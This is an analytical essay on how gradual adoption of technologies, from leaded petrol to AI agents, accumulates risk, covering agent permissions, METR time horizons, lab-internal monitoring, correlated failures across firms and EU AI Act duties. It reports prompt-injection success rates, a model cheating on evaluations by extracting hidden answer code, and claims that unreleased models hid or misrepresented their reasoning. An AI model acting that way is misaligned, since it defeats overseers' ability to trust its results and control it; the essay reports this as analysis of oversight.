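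Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only people who would have lived if their infections had responded to the drugs. A larger figure, 4.71 million, counts everyone who died of a resistant infection and would have lived without an infection. The smaller figure better measures the harm that resistance adds, and they forecast that it will reach 1.91 million in 2050.

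These totals do not show that people should have used antibiotics less from the start. Penicillin and its successors have saved enormous numbers of lives, and many prescriptions would be worthwhile even if doctors counted the full harm to strangers. The stronger objection is to unnecessary use, such as antibiotics for colds or for healthy farm animals. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and wider access to suitable antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, so part of the remedy is to give more antibiotics to people who lack them.

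Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from antimicrobial resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80 per cent among people aged 70 and over. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, a 2026 review, attributes the fall largely to vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care. People can therefore reduce the harm without eliminating resistance.

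No single authority could have prevented antibiotic resistance. Doctors, pharmacists, farmers and patients all decide how antibiotics are used, and resistant bacteria cross borders, so overuse in one country harms people in others, even where antibiotics are used carefully. Surgery, chemotherapy and organ transplants now depend on effective antibiotics, so resistance is more dangerous and it is impossible to stop using them.

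### Chlorofluorocarbons

Early household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure or kill people if they leaked. In 1928, Midgley, who had also led the work on leaded petrol, helped develop a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant that was neither flammable nor very toxic. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont began selling CFCs as Freon around 1930. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics.

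Every new refrigerator that used chlorofluorocarbons was safer for its owner than one that used ammonia. Inspecting a refrigerator could not have revealed the harm, because the damage happened in the ozone layer, many kilometres overhead, and no one yet knew the mechanism.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The reactions that destroy ozone also regenerate the chlorine, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued.

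In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland had identified the right danger, but scientists building on their work had expected a slow global decline of a few per cent. They had not foreseen that reactions on icy polar clouds would make the loss so severe over Antarctica.

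Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so even a prompt end to production could not remove those already released. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

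### Why the world gave up CFCs faster than lead

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 1923 | About 1930 |
| Early scientific warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Independent measurements that changed the debate | 1965 | 1985 |
| First national limits in the US that lasted | 1973 (upheld in 1976) | 1978 |
| Start of a global effort to end use | 2002 | 1987 |
| End of use in the slowest countries | 2021 | 2010 (deadline for production) |

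Leaded gasoline use ended 99 years after the first warning, compared with 36 years for CFCs. Within the United States, the difference is much smaller if we count for lead from 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the northern atmosphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. The government acted eight years later.

Part of the explanation is who did the research. Kovarik describes how Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, dominated the study of lead from the 1920s to the 1960s. Kehoe argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold. Patterson, who came to the subject while trying to date the Earth, found that earlier scientists had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead. He lost research funding because of this work. No CFC manufacturer had similar control over atmospheric science, so independent scientists tested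 Molina and Rowland's hypothesis much sooner.

Commercial interests also differed. Substitutes for both lead and CFCs existed or were within reach, but Ethyl's business was lead, while DuPont could expect to sell the replacements for CFCs. A worldwide phase-out would also stop competitors from undercutting DuPont with the old product. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and American lead policy later changed partly because carmakers needed catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet new limits on other pollutants.

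Finally, CFCs released anywhere damage the ozone layer everyone shares, so rich countries had a reason to seek a treaty and to help poorer countries pay to comply. Lead from petrol does most of its harm near the road, so a rich country could protect its own children by changing its petrol, and had less reason to worry about children elsewhere.

The replacements for CFCs brought a problem of their own. Many were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

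### Social media

Social media is the closest comparison from computing, but the evidence of harm is much weaker. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that a feed can narrow what someone sees even if every post in it is acceptable. People choose posts that fit their views, the posts influence those views, and the platform uses their next choices to select more posts. A moderator who judged each post separately would miss this feedback. The paper cites research in which people who received approval for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it.

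Li and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that chatbots could tighten the loop, because a chatbot can write a new answer to one person's worries and may remember them the next week. Someone who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that friends cannot be trusted might receive a series of kind, plausible replies that together make reconciliation harder. In a four-week trial they discuss, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use, and the kind assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. A separate three-week study did find that a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world interactions.

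Researchers disagree about how much harm social media causes. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames it for much of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. But Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. However, in one experiment, Americans who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks had a small improvement in wellbeing.

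A small average effect could hide serious harm to a minority. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others, and little change for the rest. The loss from lead was also small in most children, but researchers could measure lead in blood and teeth and compare it with test scores. Exposure to a social media feed has no equivalent measure, since an hour with friends and an hour of abuse may look the same in usage data.

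If harm became clear, a few companies could change their products quickly, as CFC manufacturers could. But many businesses now rely on these platforms to find customers, and a teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who stay.

### Selection, and the record of commercial aviation

Lead, antibiotics and CFCs are familiar examples because they caused harm, so they cannot show how often gradual adoption causes harm. Mobile phones also spread to billions of people, amid fears that years of use might cause brain cancer. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. To estimate how often gradual adoption ends badly, someone would need a list of gradually adopted technologies chosen without knowing how they turned out.

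Commercial aviation is also a selected case, but its gradual expansion went well. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airline traffic grew from roughly 310 million passengers in 1970 to 4.5 billion in 2019. With 2019 traffic, the later rate implies about 330 deaths a year, compared with about 12,900 at the earlier rate. The earlier rate implies nearly 900 deaths for 1970, so expected annual deaths fell even though traffic grew.

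Investigation made much of this possible. In January 1954, a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight. The airline grounded its Comets but resumed flights in March, before anyone had found the cause, and another broke up in April. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue, a result that engineers everywhere could use.

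Regulators have also extended permissions in steps, as they did for airlines with a measured record of safety. American rules long kept most twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport. In 1985, regulators began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines failed in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours. In 1988, they allowed 180 minutes on stricter terms, including a limit of about one failure in 50,000 hours.

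The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the mistake of judging small changes separately can still happen in aviation. Boeing designed software that could push the aircraft's nose down, then raised the limit on how far it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the safety documents that regulators used still gave the lower figure. After a crash in October 2018, regulators let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash followed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

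### Where AI resembles each

Some AI failures resemble air accidents. If the office assistant pays a forged invoice, the firm can find the payment, examine the assistant's records and change its permissions the same day. A developer that hosts a model can correct it for every customer much faster than airlines can refit a fleet. But the lessons may not last as long, because an aircraft design stays in service for decades while developers replace their models within months. An air crash also has a natural limit on the number of people it can kill, and independent investigators have legal powers to examine it. (Learning from AI accidents depends on further conditions about how early and how clearly they occur.)

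Other possible effects of AI resemble those of lead. People might gradually lose skills, rely too heavily on a system's judgement, or lose bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The change in one person could be too small to notice, and developers hold much of the data needed to study it. As happened with lead, there could also be no unexposed group left for comparison, so researchers need to take measurements before adoption is nearly universal.

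Like antibiotics, AI can benefit the person using it while causing problems for others. An applicant may gain from using AI to write a job application, while employers who receive thousands of similar applications find them less informative. But banning the tool would take it away from applicants who struggle to write.

AI shares with CFCs a small number of leading producers, which makes control easier, but open-weight models also share the problem of recall.

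One system can belong to several of these groups at once. For example, a firm might use its log of payment errors to improve its AI office assistant every month, while its accountants slowly forget how to check the accounts without the assistant.

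## What AI systems were allowed to do, 2022 to 2026

The office assistant is imaginary, but AI companies have taken nearly all of its eight steps with real products.

| Date | Step | Scale that moved most |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public, free of charge | Access |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins let some users search the web, run code and call other companies' services | Integration |
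| October 2024 | Anthropic's Claude can operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing | Autonomy and integration |
| November 2024 | Anthropic publishes the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI to other software | Integration |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator fills in forms and places orders on websites | Autonomy |
| February 2025 | Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer | Autonomy and integration |
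| April 2025 | Claude can read a user's Gmail and Google Calendar | Integration |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent combines Operator's abilities with research and running code | Autonomy and access |
| September 2025 | Americans can buy from some online shops inside ChatGPT | Integration |
| August 2026 | Anthropic has about 30,000 agents at work inside the company at any one time | Autonomy |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cites 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT | Access |

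### Who got which abilities

Access to AI jumped when ChatGPT launched and gained a million users in five days. After that, access grew mostly because people kept signing up, which nobody had to approve. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so the figure of 1.2 billion implies the number doubled about every nine and a half months.

Developers were more careful with systems that could take actions. OpenAI first gave plugins to a small group of testers, Anthropic offered computer use to developers as a trial, and OpenAI at first limited Operator to Americans paying $200 a month. Six months later, OpenAI opened ChatGPT agent to people paying $20 a month. Releasing systems in this order makes each decision easier and much smaller than giving an agent to millions of people at once. Only a few people can use a system when it first gets more autonomy, and by the time the developer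 widens access, people have already used the feature for months.

Connecting AI assistants to other programs became easier after Anthropic published its standard. Linking ten assistants to a hundred programs would otherwise take 1,000 separate connections, but with a shared standard each assistant and each program needs only one adapter, or 110 in all. OpenAI and Google, both competitors of Anthropic, announced support within five months. The standard recommends that a person be able to refuse each use of a tool, but it can't enforce this, so whoever builds the assistant decides whether to allow refusals.

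Programming shows how far the connections have spread. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code's share of all public changes to code on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at 4.5 per cent, or 2.6 million a week. Inside Anthropic, people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. A company in that position can slow down, hire more reviewers or review less carefully, and only the last of these costs nothing at the time. (Other firms have adopted agents more slowly.)

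### What happened to four safeguards

In March 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browser that could read web pages but not submit forms. ChatGPT therefore could not use it to make purchases or send messages, regardless of instructions from the user or on a web page. OpenAI removed this limit 22 months later in Operator, which was built to fill in forms.

Operator also asked the user to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email, and handed over control when a site required a password or payment details. It refused some tasks, such as bank transfers, and required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites. OpenAI kept the main safeguards in ChatGPT agent, but the new system was available to many more people and could do more, so each confirmation had to prevent a wider range of mistakes.

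Anthropic loosened one safeguard on Claude's use of computers, isolation, and added others. In October 2024, it advised developers to run Claude on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one, and to keep sensitive data away from Claude. In August 2025, it began testing Claude inside the Chrome browser, where Claude could act in accounts the user was logged in to. Anthropic limited the trial to 1,000 subscribers, blocked financial sites and required Claude to get permission for risky actions.

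The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in a web page or an email. In Anthropic's tests, such attacks worked 23.6 per cent of the time without the new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. By November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 per cent for a newer model on a different test, and then widened access. This is a fair example of gradual deployment working as its supporters intend, although 1 per cent is still a high rate when an attacker can try thousands of times.

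Claude Code has always asked permission before each action by default, but users can turn the requests off. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox, which confines Claude to certain files and websites and lets it work freely within them. Anthropic found that this cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. The sandbox may protect people better than a tired programmer who approves every request, but people now review far fewer of Claude's actions.

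OpenAI loosened the first safeguard and largely kept the second, while Anthropic replaced the third with others. The fourth remained the default, but fewer actions depended on it. In 2026, developers also restricted some launches to selected users, a clearer case of tightening.

### What models can do

What AI systems are allowed to do is only loosely related to what they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of ability, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

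METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. A curve of this kind can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

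| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

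The first five rows are estimates that METR (2026) published in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported the figure in the last row in April. Between those dates, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent.

The growth is far too large to be an artefact of the method, but its speed is less certain. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with a larger one. The change of method also raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take.

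This makes it hard to tell a small step from a large jump. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 runs from slightly below GPT-5.2's estimate to about eleven times that estimate. The comparison may be more reliable than that range suggests, because both models attempted the same tasks. Even so, Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of the upper limit of its ability.

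Later models were even harder to measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that level. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

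METR released a set of longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

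Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a poor guide to reliability. Under the formula above, with b set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 7 minutes. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks. A firm deciding whether to let an assistant pay invoices needs the 99 per cent figure. It also needs to know how much a failure would cost, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that mistakes carry a penalty in very few of METR's original tasks.

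In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the charts overstate what AI can do at work. Naam reads OpenAI's data on its internal tasks as showing a much shorter time horizon at 80 per cent success, with far slower growth between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but the gap is a good reason not to set an agent's permissions by its time horizon.

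### What users let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at permission directly, using records from Claude Code and about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

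Experience probably explains part of this rise, but people who trusted Claude from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it. Experienced users still paid attention, interrupting Claude in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next stop), compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to intervening when something looked wrong. That works well for a faulty edit, which a programmer can undo, but badly for an email that has already been sent.

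The median turn of unsupervised work lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic saying in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours on building an app. Demonstrations of that kind are very weak evidence about ordinary use.

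The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. It contrasts its 99.9th percentile turn length, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and agents usually work several times faster than people. At seven times the speed, an agent would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the most ambitious users may already have been close to the limit of what the model could do, though the typical user was far from it.

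In a sample of 998,481 actions by other companies' agents, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see every check that its customers had in place.

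### Use inside the companies

AI companies also let agents work on their own research, often with models that no one outside the company can use. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

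The index rests on the company's own records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that AI helps rate AI's work. Outside evidence is consistent with the index. METR spent 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though staff used Claude mainly as an assistant. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

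According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year, and in August it said it had not reached that point. METR's best estimate for October is almost exactly at that threshold, with a range that extends well above and below it. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold without anyone knowing when. Faster progress also leaves less time to study each model before the next one arrives, which weakens the case for learning from small steps.

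In August, a monitoring system at Anthropic examined every action by the company's internal agents before it took effect. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which people saw about 50. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, and the published totals are not enough to tell which. The people who supervise these agents now rely mostly on other AI systems to select what they review.

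The most worrying claims about internal models have the least public evidence behind them. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models were hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

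Two dozen sources show that the debate is real, but not how many employees share these fears, and outsiders cannot check the claims about the models. The companies did not deny the concerns when they replied. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The spokesperson's point matters for any proposal to withhold a model, because staff can keep extending the model's permissions inside the company. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

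### Small steps and large jumps

ChatGPT's launch suddenly widened access to AI, and Operator suddenly expanded the kinds of things a widely sold AI product could do. Time horizons, automatic approval and the number of connected programs grew more gradually, though still quickly.

Some apparent jumps may consist of small steps. Anthropic's index rates work from AL0 to AL5, but the 26 per cent figure counts only work that has reached AL4, so a modest improvement can move many tasks past that level. If Claude's level of involvement varied across tasks in a bell curve, and the whole curve shifted up by 0.28 standard deviations each month, the share of tasks that had reached AL4 would rise from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent after three months and 26 per cent after six. AI would go from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it in half a year, even though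 the way people worked changed little in any one month.

Developers also explained their safeguards when they made the large jumps. Because OpenAI was selling a new product, it had to say what Operator would refuse to do. Nobody had to make a similar statement as Claude Code's longest unsupervised turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth did not follow model releases, so a company that reviewed its safeguards only at each release could have missed it.

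## Risk created by many separate decisions of companies that build on AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic set the permissions of their own products, but other companies build agents on the same models and decide what those agents may do. A company may assess its own agent carefully without considering how many other firms depend on the same model.

### Who controls what

The firm with the office assistant licensed a model from its developer and set up everything else itself. If a firm instead buys a finished agent from an application builder, the chain has four parties.

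| | Permissions | Data access | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model to refuse some requests and sets terms of use | Chooses the training data | Can recommend that people approve certain actions |
| Application builder | Chooses which tools the agent can have | Builds connections to mail, files and customer records | Sets the default |
| Deploying firm | Turns tools on for its staff | Connects its own data | Keeps or changes the default |
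| User | Gives the agent tasks | May add files or accounts | Approves or refuses actions, if the agent asks |

One company can fill several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 prominent agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT agent, and can see how people use the product. HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and its business customers design their own agents by filling in templates. These agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set one to run in the background without approval, for example whenever a record changes. Customers make that choice without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every use.

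### What a developer's tests leave out

An application builder that can switch each of 20 tools on or off can create more than a million different agents, even before connecting any data. The model developer can test the combinations that look most dangerous, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a particular set of tools is used in a particular setting.

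One example is a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. The first attempt lost money. Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results improved substantially. The same system then ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but the good results in Anthropic's office had been a poor guide to how the system would perform at the Journal.

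A combination of AI systems can also become dangerous after each vendor has tested its own system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third's output to help allocate beds.

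Suppose the first system overstates the risk to elderly patients, and its vendor corrects this. The scores are now more accurate, but the ward system treats these patients as lower-risk and waits longer before alerting a nurse. If the ward system's vendor set the alarm thresholds using the old scores, the correction could make the ward less safe, even though nobody changed the ward system.

### A thousand firms and one flaw

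Suppose a thousand firms let agents make payments, and each firm has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. The average is one failure a year, whether the failures are independent or all come from a single flaw in a model the firms share. But a shared flaw could cause failures at all thousand firms in the same year, which is extremely unlikely if the failures are independent.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
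|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | About 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than ten failures in a year | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of firms that fail if the flaw takes effect | Not applicable | All 1,000 |

A thousand failures in one year probably do more harm than one failure a year for a thousand years, so the average number of failures is probably a poor guide to the harm. If one firm cannot pay its suppliers, a bank can lend to the suppliers until the firm recovers, but banks may be unable to help the suppliers of a thousand firms at once. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures in a year, the expected harm from the shared flaw would be 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000 units a year, compared with about 2 units from independent failures.

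If only a tenth of each firm's risk came from the shared flaw, the chance of all thousand firms failing together would still be 1 in 10,000 a year. That is about ten thousand times the chance that more than ten would fail in a year if their failures were independent.

Firms also learn less from experience when their agents share a flaw. If failures were independent, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one within two years, and other firms could learn from it. If the shared flaw were the only source of failure, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no failure in a century, and the firms might reasonably conclude that their agents were safe.

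Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. Firms give their agents different tools and data, so a flaw may affect only some of them. But an attacker who finds an email that tricks one firm's agent can send it to the other 999. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that when many agents run from one specification, they can all have the same flaw, unlike a workforce of people who think independently. This is a good reason to expect some correlation, but we cannot infer from it how much.

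### When agents deal with other companies' agents

In a framework written for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by who governs the agents. A single organisation may control all of them, several organisations may agree on shared rules (as in an online marketplace), or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority.

If the office assistant only hands work to the firm's other agents, the firm can inspect or stop every one of them. If it orders paper from a supplier's sales agent, the firm controls only its own agent. When an order goes wrong, investigators may need records from both companies to find the cause. If the assistant deals with an agent on the open internet, the firm may not know who runs that agent.

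In mid-2026, these risks still lay mostly in the future. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another. But consumers' own agents had started to use companies' services as customers. An agent that a company put on its website to talk to people might therefore end up talking to other agents, even though the company never decided to allow that.

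### What companies disclose about their agents

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information about each of the 30 agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents that businesses configure for themselves had the largest gaps, with 66 per cent of entries empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23.

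A company with missing information may still have tested its product. Some companies may share results privately with customers, and others may not have noticed the request to correct their entries, since only four companies gave substantive comments. But a firm choosing an agent from public documents often cannot tell whether anyone has tested the complete product. Only four agents had their own system cards, and a card for the underlying model contains little information about the tools an application builder has added.

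Nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. The thirty products therefore give much less protection against a shared flaw than thirty products built on separate models would.

### How many firms use them

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

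American government figures cover a much wider range of firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used some kind of AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI in a business function around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

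Growth is harder to measure because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The Bureau had asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", then began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Any rise after the change could therefore come partly from the new wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, based on the old question alone.

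### How the EU AI Act divides responsibility

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system. The strictest duties for systems apply to those classed as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, education or critical infrastructure. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties since August 2026.

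The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online text of the Act as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which another company can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already in use or on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk; or
- it changes the purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

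For example, a company might license a general-purpose assistant to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it leaves the underlying technology unchanged, because it has changed the system's purpose. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known faults and give access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

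According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the European Commission treats a company that significantly changes a model as the provider of the modified model. It assumes a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An integrator could give an agent access to payments and turn off human approval without any training, so it would stay below this threshold however much more dangerous the agent became. The rules for high-risk systems might still apply, but only if the use was on the Act's list of high-risk uses or the agent was part of a regulated product.

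### Gaps between the duties

The hospital's four systems could all comply with the Act while becoming more dangerous in combination. The first system's vendor had planned for the update in the original assessment, so the update probably does not count as a substantial modification, and the other vendors have changed nothing. Schnurr finds it unclear who should then be responsible for the combined system.

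Information can also fail to reach the company that needs it. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. CERRE (2025), a European regulatory research centre, points out that developers and the companies that build on their models have no duty to tell each other about serious incidents if the model falls below the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", the category for the most capable models. If one firm's agent made a disastrous payment because of a fault in such a model, the other 999 firms might not hear about it.

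General-purpose assistants can also drift into high-risk uses. A personnel department might have one summarise CVs and later compare candidates' skills, until its comparisons largely determine who gets an interview, even though no one decided to build a recruitment system. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would partly address this. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under these guidelines, a disclaimer would not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's own materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

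Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. These checks would assess the cumulative change to each system, but they would add to companies' costs and would not measure the risk of many firms relying on one model.

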